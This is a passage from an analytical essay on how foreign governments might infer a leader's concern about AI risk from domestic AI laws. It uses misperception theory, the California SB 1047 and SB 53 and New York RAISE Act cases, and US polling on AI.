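Observers can also miss the pressure entirely. Robert Jervis's *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) lists ways governments misread each other. One hypothesis, as summarised in lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, is that states exaggerate how centralised, disciplined and coordinated other states' behaviour is.

A quarrel over Samoa in the late 1880s shows how this can happen. The American and German governments were both trying to settle the dispute, but their agents on the islands kept provoking each other. According to Jervis, each government tended to assume that its own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy. Each therefore thought the other was answering a friendly policy with hostility.

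The same assumption leads observers to treat a legislature's bill as evidence of the president's own beliefs. An observer who thinks the president controls everything has no reason to ask about pressure, so he uses the probabilities for a rule made without pressure and arrives at 0.84. If the president was giving in to voters, the correct estimate was 0.36, which makes this the largest error in the example.

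Jervis thought officials' experience of their own political system partly determines what they notice in others. He cites the historian Louis Hartz, who argued that Americans struggled to understand social conflict in Europe and Asia because they had never had a social revolution. By the same logic, an official in a state where no important law passes against the leader's wishes may find it hard to picture a president signing a bill she thinks is silly. An official who has spent his career among lobbyists might make the opposite mistake and look for a lobby behind a law the president wrote herself.

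Officials can also misread a rule because of what is already on their minds. In November 1941, Washington warned General Short at Pearl Harbor to expect "hostile action", meaning an attack from outside. Short was worried about sabotage and thought the warning referred to that. Jervis uses the episode to show how sender and receiver can misunderstand each other when neither intends to deceive. A foreign official who works on catastrophic AI risk all day could likewise read "AI safety act" and think of extinction, when the legislators who voted for it were thinking of fraud and teenagers using chatbots.

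A government that does mean to send a message can also misjudge how clear it is, because people who have spent months on a plan tend to think its meaning is obvious. In the first eighteen months of the Second World War, Germany and, to a lesser extent, Britain wanted to keep limits on bombing. Each knew its own limits and its reasons for apparent exceptions, such as the German attack on Rotterdam, and wrongly assumed the other side could see them too. A president who pushed a licensing law through out of fear might never explain her motive to her rival, because after many meetings it seems too obvious to mention.

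Walsh (2007), in *Do States Play Signaling Games?*, criticises scholars for a version of the centralisation error, since their models usually give a state one set of beliefs and one ranking of outcomes. In the late 1980s, however, the United States was willing to restructure NATO in ways that would reassure the Soviet Union but offered little economic aid, which arguably mattered more to the Soviets. A single actor with a single level of trust should have been equally willing to do both. Walsh explains the difference by who had to agree. President Bush and congressional Democrats wanted similar things on political cooperation, but the Democrats favoured much larger economic concessions than Bush did, and he could block those concessions.

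Anyone who inferred "America's" level of trust from the aid budget would have been measuring Bush's trust, and only on that issue. An AI law is harder to interpret because the observer first has to find out whose preference prevailed.

### Why a welcome act earns little credit

The centralisation bias alone would lead rivals to consistently give leaders too much credit for AI rules, but observers also seem to explain an adversary's welcome acts differently from its other acts. Jonathan Mercer argued in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) that a reputation for resolve isn't worth fighting for, because adversaries won't draw the expected conclusion when a state backs down. NIDS, a research institute of Japan's defence ministry, traces his argument to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain behaviour by character when circumstances are enough to explain it. When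 judging themselves, people attribute their good behaviour to character and their bad behaviour to circumstances.

Mercer expects roughly the reverse for adversaries. Observers think an adversary's unwelcome actions show what he is like, but that the situation forced him to take the welcome ones. A government that wants its rival to slow down would then say that voters forced the rival's president to accept a licensing law, and that a later repeal showed what she really believed.

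The evidence on Mercer's theory is mixed. He predicts that a state won't get a reputation for weakness from an act that its adversary welcomes. *Militant Islam and the Futile Fight for Reputation* challenges that prediction using militant Islamists' views of American and Soviet interventions since the 1980s. It argues that the militants' biases undercut any reputation for resolve even when the intervening power stood firm. If so, observers may explain an act in whatever way suits what they already want to believe, whether or not they welcome it.

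There is more direct evidence that observers are less ready to believe conciliatory acts than hostile ones. In the survey experiment reported in *Quick on the Draw*, a study of American negativity bias, respondents found the mobilisation of a small part of an army credible as a sign of aggression, but didn't regard the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. This finding may not fully apply to AI laws, since a troop withdrawal may be easier to reverse than a statute. Still, a state that hopes to reassure a rival with a modest AI rule shouldn't expect the rival to give it as much weight as a modest expansion of the state's military AI programme.

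Mercer and Jervis together suggest that a hostile observer may err in either direction about how centralised his rival is, choosing whichever description supports the conclusion he began with. He might see one determined government behind a new data centre and quarrelling interest groups behind a new safety law, and both descriptions could be partly true.

### Hawks, doves and the same evidence

Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) studies how governments read their adversaries in three cases: the Carter administration's view of the Soviet Union, the second Reagan administration's, and Britain's view of Nazi Germany in the 1930s. Yarhi-Milo examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and interviewed former officials, to learn whether observers attended to costly actions, to military strength, or to whatever their own beliefs and jobs led them to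 notice. The third explanation fitted the evidence best.

She expects those who already distrust an adversary to dismiss even costly reassurance, either as deception or as a reflection of the adversary's economic or domestic political interests. By this argument, a hawk will attribute an adversary's domestic AI rules to pressure whether or not there was any. The hawk may be right, but an analyst should ask him which groups applied the pressure and what they could have done to the president.

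Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, is a clear example. In 1990 he acknowledged that Gorbachev had accepted exactly the missile treaty Reagan had wanted for seven years. But he didn't think the treaty or the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant the Soviet Union had given up its aggressive plans. Twelve years later, he was still calling Gorbachev a committed Communist.

Reagan and Shultz saw the same events and changed their minds. Yarhi-Milo identifies the decisive moments as the start of the withdrawal from Afghanistan in April 1988 and the Communist Party conference at which Gorbachev proposed competitive elections, term limits and an independent judiciary. So a domestic choice helped persuade Reagan once it was large enough to look irreversible.

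Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, tested for this kind of difference in two survey experiments on the American public, using the 2015 deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. They thought the cost of a signal depended partly on the recipient, and not only on the signal itself as in standard theories, because people embrace information that fits their general outlook and dismiss information that doesn't. That would explain why, as mentioned earlier, doves updated more readily than hawks, so costly signals drove the two groups further apart.

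Some of that pattern could appear without any bias. Suppose a dove puts the chance that a foreign president is concerned at 0.60, a hawk puts it at 0.05, and both correctly judge that a law passed under pressure has a likelihood ratio of 1.29. The dove's estimate rises six points, to 0.66, and the hawk's rises one, to 0.06. The gap between them grows even though both gave the evidence the same weight.

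Stronger evidence makes bias easier to spot. After a law that nobody demanded, with its ratio of 12, the dove should go to 0.95 and the hawk to 0.39, a shift of about 35 points each. A hawk who stays at 0.05 is treating the law as no evidence at all. Yarhi-Milo gives a general test. Under Bayesian updating, two people with the same starting belief and the same uncertainty should respond alike to the same costly signal. If they don't, something besides Bayesian updating is affecting their responses.

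Walsh is more hopeful that a steady run of costly signals should eventually bring hawks' and doves' estimates close together, if both follow Bayes' rule. In the example, a second unprompted law would move the hawk's estimate to 0.88 and the dove's above 0.99. But the second law has to be separate evidence. If the same hidden deal with a coalition partner produced both laws, the second adds almost nothing. The hawk also has to treat the evidence fairly, which Weinberger doesn't seem to have done.

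Putting the question to a committee doesn't necessarily help either. In a large group experiment, Kertzer and his coauthors found that groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and then revised them less when new information arrived. The experiment didn't test judgments about fear of a technology, but a cabinet that has agreed on its first impression of a foreign president could likewise revise it less than any of its members would alone.

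### Leaders and their intelligence services look at different things

Observers can misread a law only if they notice it, and Yarhi-Milo found that political leaders give great weight to *vivid* information (personal, concrete and emotionally engaging), even when the other side gives up nothing by providing it. Reagan met Gorbachev at four summits, came to like him, and repeatedly cited his own impressions as a reason to believe him. He also gave Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union. When some of them began to receive exit permits, Reagan took this as a sign that quiet diplomacy was working.

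Neville Chamberlain relied on the same kind of evidence. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, he wrote that Hitler had struck him as "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Other members of his cabinet judged Hitler by his record of breaking promises. Chamberlain abandoned his view only after Germany invaded Czechoslovakia in March 1939, breaking a promise Hitler had made to him personally.

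The American intelligence community's joint estimates, by contrast, judged Soviet intentions mainly from Soviet military power. Yarhi-Milo attributes this to the agencies' expertise, since they devoted most of their effort to tracking weapons. Through 1987 and 1988 they described Gorbachev's initiatives as tactical, and they didn't revise their view of Soviet aims until mid-1989, about a year after Reagan and Shultz did. An estimate published five days after the Berlin Wall fell still warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

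If intelligence services treat AI in the same way, they will presumably count chips, data centres and large training runs. A licensing law would barely change their assessment until it slowed one of these. This is a reasonable way to measure a law's effect but a poor way to find out what a president believes, because a president who is frightened of AI can sign a law that takes years to have any effect. A rival country's leader may care less about the law than about whether she seemed sincere when they met. He might give a trivial rule great weight because he had personally asked her for it.

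Yarhi-Milo didn't try to establish whether her observers were right, and all three of her cases involve democracies judging non-democracies. So it is an open question how an authoritarian government would read an American AI law, though Jervis's point about political experience gives some reason to expect it to see more central control than there is.

### Which way the errors run

A rival gives a leader too much credit for a rule when he overlooks the legislature and the voters, assumes that foreign legislators share his own worries, or wants to believe the leader because he likes her. He gives her too little when he distrusts her so much that he accepts any domestic explanation, looks only at hardware, or forgets that she may have encouraged the pressure herself. Governments that already regard each other as adversaries probably give too little credit more often than too much. The experiments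 on conciliatory gestures, Weinberger's example and the intelligence estimates all support this. Trusting leaders, and officials who know little about how the other country makes its laws, are more likely to give too much.

These errors can cancel out. A hawk who ignores all evidence of pressure, but also refuses to give the rival credit for anything, might reach the correct estimate of 0.36 for bad reasons. His estimate for a president who acted without pressure would then be far too low.

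An analyst can guard against some of this by writing down, before the president decides, what she would conclude from each possible decision. The average of those conclusions, weighted by how likely each decision is, must equal her present estimate. In the example, a president under pressure enacts the law with probability 0.76, which would raise the estimate to 0.36, and refuses with probability 0.24, which would lower it to 0.13. The weighted average is 0.30, her present estimate. If a veto would lower an estimate, a signature must raise it, at least a little. A colleague therefore contradicts himself if he says that a veto would prove the president doesn't care but that a signature would mean nothing because of the pressure.

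## Tracing who caused a law: California and New York

How much a rule should change the analyst's estimate depends mostly on whether an unconcerned leader would also have enacted it. She can't observe that directly, but she can reconstruct how the rule came about and see what the leader contributed. Political scientists call this *process tracing*. They list the rival explanations for a single event and look for the evidence each would have left in the steps leading up to it.

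California and New York are good places to trace who caused a law. Both states have enacted frontier AI laws since 2025, both governors heard from powerful people on each side, and reporters covered much of the bargaining.

### Six questions about a law

The analyst can take these questions in roughly the order in which events happen.

1. Who drafted the text? A leader who wrote a rule chose its contents. One who signed somebody else's bill may only have chosen between that bill and nothing.
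2. Who first asked for it? Legislators often introduce bills that an outside group brought to them.
3. Who could have stopped it? People reveal little by letting a rule pass if they had no power to block it.
4. When did the chief executive take a position? Someone who spoke up before the campaign began probably has views of her own.
5. What did the chief executive change? The analyst should compare the text before and after the executive's staff became involved, and find out who asked for each difference.
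6. What would have happened without that person? If nearly anyone in the office would have enacted the same law, it is poor evidence about the person who did.

The answers differ in how much they prove. A *hoop test* checks for evidence that must exist if an explanation is true. If a governor vetoed a bill for a donor's sake, for example, the donor must have opposed it before the veto. Failing the test rules out the explanation, but passing it doesn't prove much. A *smoking-gun test* checks for evidence that would hardly exist unless the explanation were true, such as a memo telling the governor to veto the bill for that donor's sake. Finding the memo would nearly settle the matter, but its absence proves little because most people don't write them.

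### The bill that Newsom vetoed

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047, which would have put binding safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that openly took the campaigners' side, quotes a press account that traces the idea to "A.I. salons" where Wiener met researchers, entrepreneurs and activists. Three organisations co-sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped develop and promote it. The Center for AI Safety and the youth group Encode Justice feared catastrophe. Economic Security California Action wanted AI's benefits to be widely shared, and contributed a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers.

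Together they were an advocacy coalition with mixed motives, and Wiener championed the bill in the legislature. He told the broadcaster KQED that people were already trying to cause the harms in question, and that large models could make it easier to shut down a power grid or build a chemical weapon. Nobody credits Governor Gavin Newsom with drafting the bill or asking for it.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer had to be able to shut it down completely and write a detailed safety protocol. The bill barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. That ban is a fairly strong form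 of restraint, so observers would have learned more from Newsom's signature on this bill than from his signature on most AI laws.

Elon Musk supported the bill, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged Newsom to sign it. Meta opposed it, while OpenAI and Representative Nancy Pelosi worried that it would stifle innovation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*. Google and Facebook together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in California in the first half of 2024, but that sum covered dozens of other measures, so it is a poor guide to how hard they fought this bill.

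The California Senate passed an early version of SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047*, 2024). The Legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but CalMatters reported that it had not done so since 1979, so in practice Newsom could kill the bill alone once it reached him.

He did not commit until the end. In mid-September he stood backstage at a conference while two leaders in the field argued over the bill, and he later told the Los Angeles Times that with such bills "it depends on who the last person on the call was". He also said he wanted to maintain "our dominance", and that he felt responsible for addressing some of the more extreme concerns about AI, which he thought many people shared. He may have exaggerated his indecision, but a governor who was sure a catastrophe was likely, or sure it wasn't,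 probably wouldn't talk about the decision this way.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting and did not rest on enough empirical evidence. Yet he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve.

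CalMatters counted 183 vetoes that year, about 18 per cent of the bills Newsom acted on after the Legislature adjourned, so this veto was not a sign of unusual hostility.

### What changed before SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had recruited experts to help the state design workable rules. They included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly criticised SB 1047. Astral Codex Ten took her appointment as a sign that he wasn't serious. The group's final report, published in June 2025, endorsed a "trust but verify" approach that relied heavily on transparency, and proposed independent testing of models.

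Wiener built his next bill, SB 53, around that report, and some of the same people were behind the bill. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025) described the law as the end of a multi-year campaign that the organisation had led with Wiener, Encode and the Safe AI Project. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

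| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only for those with revenue above $500 million |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban; developers publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks |
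| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Optional; developers disclose whether outsiders took part in their assessments |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat |
| Largest penalties | 10 per cent of the cost of training computation, then 30 per cent for repeat violations | $1 million |

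The SB 1047 penalties in the table would have applied to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty for a first violation could have reached $10 million for a model that cost $100 million in computation.

SB 53 was stricter a few weeks before it passed. The Assembly's floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), lists thirteen recent amendments. Among other changes, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and limited some reportable incidents to those that had caused harm.

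The analysis doesn't identify who requested these changes. According to San Francisco Public Press, whose coverage is sharply critical of the industry, tech lobbyists had told Wiener they disliked earlier versions. The outlet asked for records of his contacts with companies, but Wiener did not respond and legislative officials declined to release them. A news report, *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025), describes Wiener appealing directly to the major AI companies and working with Newsom's office. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), published by the governor's office, Wiener thanks Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation". So the governor's staff clearly helped shape the text, but outsiders can't tell who requested which cuts.

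Some of Newsom's influence would not appear in those records. Chris Micheli, a veteran lobbyist, told CalMatters that legislators usually respond to a veto by trying to meet the governor's objections in their next bill. Wiener could have left out the shutdown requirement without being asked, because Newsom had vetoed SB 1047. An analyst who counts only the changes that a leader's staff asked for will miss the ones that legislators made in advance to avoid another veto.

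### Four explanations of Newsom's decisions

Newsom's critics and defenders have attributed the veto to the bill's content, his donors, his ambitions and his convictions. Each explanation should also account for why he signed SB 53.

| Explanation | Facts it explains | Facts that fit it badly |
|---|---|---|
| Content: he objected to what SB 1047 required | He asked experts for a better approach and signed a bill built on their report | SB 53 also covers only the largest models |
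| Donors: wealthy opponents swayed him | Tech investors had funded him, and SB 53 lacked the duties that companies disliked most | He signed other laws that tech companies opposed |
| Ambition: he was protecting a future presidential campaign | The veto kept donors on his side, and SB 53 gave him a national achievement | A poll showed voters favouring SB 1047 |
| Conviction: he acted on his own view of the technology | He had praised technology for years, and he spoke up for both innovation and safety | He said that the decision might depend on the last caller |

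Newsom gave the content explanation, but his main argument nearly fails a hoop test. If he vetoed SB 1047 because it left out smaller models, he should have wanted the next bill to include them. But SB 53 kept the same computing threshold and added a revenue threshold. The experts had warned in their report against thresholds based on developer size, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two tech trade groups quoted that warning when they opposed SB 53. The bill also applies regardless of whether a model is used in a high-risk setting.

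Newsom could fairly reply that a size threshold does less harm when the developer only has to publish its safety plans. But that would mean he was objecting to the binding duties, not the size threshold. His request for better evidence is credible, because he commissioned a report and then signed a bill based on it.

The donor explanation has some circumstantial support. The Los Angeles Times listed the investor Ron Conway among more than half a dozen tech executives and investors who each gave over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against a recall. *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece in the newsletter Transformer, accuses Conway of lobbying to kill SB 1047 and adds that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had hired a confidant of Newsom's as a lobbyist. Those accusations come from people who wanted the bill to pass, and nobody has produced conclusive evidence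 for them.

Newsom has also defied the industry. In 2024 he signed a law against "addictive feeds" for children despite opposition from a trade group whose members included Meta, Google and Amazon. When another trade group sued to block a children's privacy law he had signed in 2022, he complained directly to tech executives. These cases show that Newsom doesn't do whatever the industry wants, but they don't refute the donor explanation, because a donor may care much less about children's feeds than about frontier AI.

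The campaigners' predictions after the veto were half right. Astral Codex Ten said Newsom had no plan to regulate the small models he claimed to be worried about, and SB 53 doesn't regulate them. The blog also mocked the idea that his committee would produce better regulation. The committee's report did lead to a law, though not one that campaigners would have preferred to SB 1047.

Newsom's ambition could explain either a veto of SB 1047 or a signature. Transformer's opinion piece argued that a man with presidential hopes could not risk alienating tech donors. But according to Astral Codex Ten, a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on found Californians in favour of the bill by 62 to 25, so an ambitious governor could have signed it too. By January 2026 Newsom was calling SB 53 "a template for the nation". Ambition therefore passes every hoop test as an explanation, but passing them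 doesn't make it more likely to be the right one.

Newsom's best-documented belief is that technology is good for California. In 2013, long before anyone could lobby him about SB 1047, he published a book that complained about how slowly governments adopt technology. Investors may therefore give him money because he already agrees with them, which complicates the donor explanation. His fear of catastrophe is much harder to establish. He wrote that the state could not wait for a disaster, but a governor trying to console disappointed supporters would have written the same thing.

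The facts fit best with a governor who preferred some regulation to none, as long as the leading companies could accept it. It is not clear whether he set that condition because of his donors or because he admires the industry. The analyst needn't settle this, because neither motive requires him to think a catastrophe likely. She might slightly raise her estimate of his concern because he commissioned the report. A governor with no interest in the subject could have vetoed the bill without commissioning one.

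### New York: a governor who rewrote the bill

Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which the state legislature passed in June 2025. Their version required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and banned the release of unsafe models. San Francisco Public Press found that 73 of the 79 letters legislators received supported the bill, and cited polling in which 84 per cent of New Yorkers backed it.

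New York's governor has an unusual power to negotiate changes to bills that have already passed. In these deals, called chapter amendments, the governor signs the original bill and the legislature's leaders promise to pass a second one that changes it. According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul has done this more than any of her predecessors, with roughly one in seven of the bills sent to her. Her wish to amend the RAISE Act was therefore ordinary.

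In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul crossed out the text of New York's RAISE Act and substituted language almost identical to California's SB 53, according to people who had reviewed the document and were cited in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She reportedly threatened a veto if her changes were not accepted, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She signed the bill on 19 December, after the sponsors had negotiated a few concessions.

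City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes the bargain. Hochul had offered California's 15-day deadline, but the sponsors won back the 72-hour one. They also got a new state office to oversee AI and a requirement that developers explain in detail how they will "handle" risks, instead of how they will "approach" them. They lost the ban on releasing unsafe models and a threshold based on the cost of computation that would have covered companies with large investments but little revenue. The maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

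The deadline may be weaker than it looks. San Francisco Public Press points out that the revised text replaced "safety incident" with "critical safety incident", and argues that in most cases the 72 hours now begin only after someone has been harmed. For example, the original bill would have required a company to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) straight away, but the revision requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury.

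Published accounts only partly show who asked for these changes. Gounardes told San Francisco Public Press that Hochul's office had insisted on using California's law as the model, and that the sponsors had failed to talk her staff out of it. He also said he and Bores had felt a lot of pressure from venture capitalists during the talks. Bloomberg Government's *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) reported that her proposal would remove key provisions that the tech industry opposed. After the signing, the industry group Tech:NYC (2025) thanked her and welcomed the alignment with California.

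Hochul was also raising money for her re-election. San Francisco Public Press, citing the New York Times, reported that she had gone to San Francisco to seek donations with help from Conway and the president of Tech:NYC. But Bores had co-hosted a fundraiser for her in October that drew AI experts and engineers and raised nearly $250,000. Both supporters and opponents of the bill were giving her money, so anyone who explains her actions by donations has to show why one side's money influenced her more.

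The companies' side got most of what it wanted, so this explanation passes its hoop test. An innocent explanation also passes: California's law had already been enacted by December, and a governor who simply wanted the same rules in both states would have copied it. To tell the two explanations apart, an analyst would want a company request dated before Hochul's first proposal, or a passage in her draft that matched a lobbyist's text and not California's.

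If Hochul had signed the bill as it arrived, New York would have had a stricter law, and if she had vetoed it, probably no law. The law exists because of Bores, Gounardes and the legislature, but Hochul is responsible for much of its weakness. It is somewhat tougher than California's because the sponsors made her go further than the Californian text she had proposed. A foreign observer who compared only the two laws might wrongly conclude that she was more worried about AI than Newsom.

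Bores's own conduct is more informative because he kept supporting the bill while running for Congress, even though a well-funded political group was working to defeat him over it. His persistence is some evidence of his own beliefs, though a candidate can also benefit from having powerful enemies.

### When companies want the rule

In September 2026 Newsom signed two more AI bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets up independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly backed the bills.

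A company can have good reasons to want regulation. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it wrote to legislators that the bill would formalise practices it and other leading developers already followed. It argued that without a law, companies might face growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes to compete. Such a rule adds little burden for a careful developer and stops less careful ones from gaining an advantage. San Francisco Public Press found that Anthropic also spent $200,000 lobbying to influence the law.

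Anthropic had since called for more than transparency. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July hearing, quotes an essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In it, he called for mandatory third-party testing of powerful models and wanted the authorities to block the release of those that failed, much as they would ground an unsafe aircraft.

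SB 813 is far less demanding. The office of its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, describes it as a voluntary framework that carries out one of the main recommendations of Newsom's expert panel. An assessment by an approved organisation might reassure a company's customers, but no company has to get one.

Besides the companies, several AI safety groups supported SB 813, which was sponsored by an organisation called Fathom. Tech trade associations opposed it, so Newsom took some political risk by signing. But the risk was small if the best-known developers were on his side, and a governor unconcerned about AI would have signed about as readily as a frightened one.

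On signing, he said that the technology's "scale and potential consequences" demanded action from every level of government (quoted in MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits*, 2026). His language was stronger than in 2024, but he had less to lose by using it.

Newsom's decisions on the three California bills followed the largest companies' positions so closely that they provide little separate evidence of what he believes about AI risk. In 2024, he vetoed a binding rule that leading developers opposed. In 2025, he signed a disclosure law that Anthropic supported and that OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose. In 2026, he signed a voluntary scheme that leading developers reportedly wanted. An analyst could learn far more about his beliefs if he signed a binding rule over these companies' united objections.

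### What governors can and cannot reveal about a national race

The people who shaped these state laws would not decide how the United States behaves in an AI race. While California and New York were writing their laws, the federal government was trying to stop such laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, describes the effort. In July 2025 the Trump administration proposed limiting some federal AI funding for states with burdensome AI rules. In December, the month Hochul signed the RAISE Act, an executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A rival government that took California's SB 53 as a sign of American restraint would have mistaken a state's policy for federal policy.

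The laws also defer to the federal government. SB 1047 would not have applied where its duties strictly conflicted with a developer's federal contract. Legislators added an exemption to SB 53 for lawful federal activity, and the revised RAISE Act has one too. If the federal government decided to race, it could do so largely outside these laws. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), Newsom acknowledged that oversight involving national security requires working with the federal government, and he asked the Legislature to align California's law with any federal standards at least as strong.

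A governor also faces different risks from a president. When Newsom weighed an AI bill, he had to think about tax revenue, jobs and companies moving away, as Musk had threatened to do. A president who capped training would risk the country's lead over a foreign military rival. Most state laws therefore fail Goldfien and colleagues' condition of cost similarity, since a governor's willingness to annoy technology companies is only weakly related to a president's willingness to fall behind a rival.

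State politics could still matter to the analyst in two ways. First, a governor may become president, so his record is some evidence about a future top decision-maker, though he would face new pressures as president. Second, state laws can shape federal ones. CSIS finds that the core elements of the state bills are already inspiring a possible federal law, so a coalition that wins in California may later put pressure on the people who matter in a race.

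For evidence about those people now, the analyst would do better to trace a federal decision, such as one from 2026 that CSIS describes. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and the White House began to consider reviewing the most capable models before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, spoke of an order under which developers would release models only "after they've been proven safe". The June order set up a voluntary scheme instead. Somebody in the administration was worried enough to propose more than that, and somebody, perhaps the same person, decided against it.

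## Measuring public and interest-group pressure in the United States

A foreign analyst can learn a good deal about domestic pressure in the United States because pollsters publish their results and political committees have to disclose their spending. She wants this information to help estimate the chance that a president who doesn't fear AI would enact a rule anyway, which was the number that mattered most in the earlier calculation.

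A headline such as "most Americans want AI regulated" shows the direction of public pressure but not how much pressure there is. Measuring that also requires knowing how strongly people feel, whether they care enough about AI to change their vote, and what worries them. The specific worry matters because a president can calm people who are angry about their electricity bills without doing anything about the training of frontier models.

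### Which way the public leans

The most quoted figure comes from a Gallup survey of September 2025. According to Gold's CNN report, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, 80 per cent of American adults believed the government should "maintain rules for AI safety and data security" even if that meant slower AI development. The question's strength is that it includes a drawback of the rules, slower development, which resembles restraint. But it combines AI safety with data security, so someone who worries about stolen bank details but has never thought about catastrophe could easily agree. And people who accept slower development in the abstract might answer differently if the question mentioned falling behind China.

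Later polls gave similar results. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, taken from 27 February to 3 March 2026, 57 per cent said that AI's risks outweighed its benefits and 34 per cent said the opposite, according to Newsmax's *Poll* (2026). NDTV Profit reports that in November, two thirds of voters told NBC's exit pollsters that AI would harm society more than it would help. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives lower figures of 58 per cent in Ohio, 56 per cent in Texas and 55 per cent in Mississippi.

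Critics of AI also feel more strongly than enthusiasts. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll from the autumn of 2026 in which 17 per cent of Americans called AI extremely bad for society and 2 per cent extremely good. Half of the respondents said AI was good for them personally, which means that many people who think it harms the country don't think it harms them.

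National totals can misstate the pressure on a particular president, because he worries most about the voters he needs. In the ABC poll, 63 per cent of Democrats thought AI was bad for society, compared with 47 per cent of Republicans, while 51 per cent of Republicans thought it was good. A Republican president therefore faces much weaker pressure from his own supporters than the national figures suggest.

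### How much voters care

After the election, the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reported that 56 per cent of voters had called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. The number seems to come from the television networks' exit polling. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, and Cato reports that 55 per cent of voters in Ohio, 57 per cent in Texas and 53 per cent in Mississippi gave the same answer.

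Voters could call as many issues a major factor as they liked, so the 56 per cent figure for AI does not by itself show that it was one of the issues that decided the election. Roughly nine in ten called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living, according to CBS News. Cato notes that AI came last in several of the NBC exit polls.

When pollsters make people choose between issues, very few choose AI. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) asked voters for their first and second choices from sixteen issues. In October, the New York Times and Siena University polled 3,494 voters, according to Financial Express' *Democrats gain ground ahead of midterms*. Cato reports that less than 1 per cent of them considered AI and data centres the most important issue for their vote.

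Two other surveys asked people to rate each issue separately. Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities. UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections* gives the Gallup survey's sample and dates. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), which covered sixteen issues, 84 per cent of registered voters called the economy very important.

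| Poll | When and whom | What people had to do | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echelon Insights | June 2026, voters | Pick a first and a second issue from a list | 1% first, 4% first or second |
| Times/Siena | 12–19 October, 3,494 voters | Name the issue that mattered most to their vote | Less than 1% |
| Gallup | 1–19 October, 1,057 registered voters | Rate 11 issues | 10th, ahead of climate change |
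| Pew Research Center | Published 8 October, registered voters | Rate 16 issues | 44% "very important", 11th |
| Exit polls | Up to and on election day, voters | Say whether AI and data centres were a factor | 56% "crucial" or "major" |

These results don't contradict each other. Many Americans care about AI, and very few care about it more than about prices.

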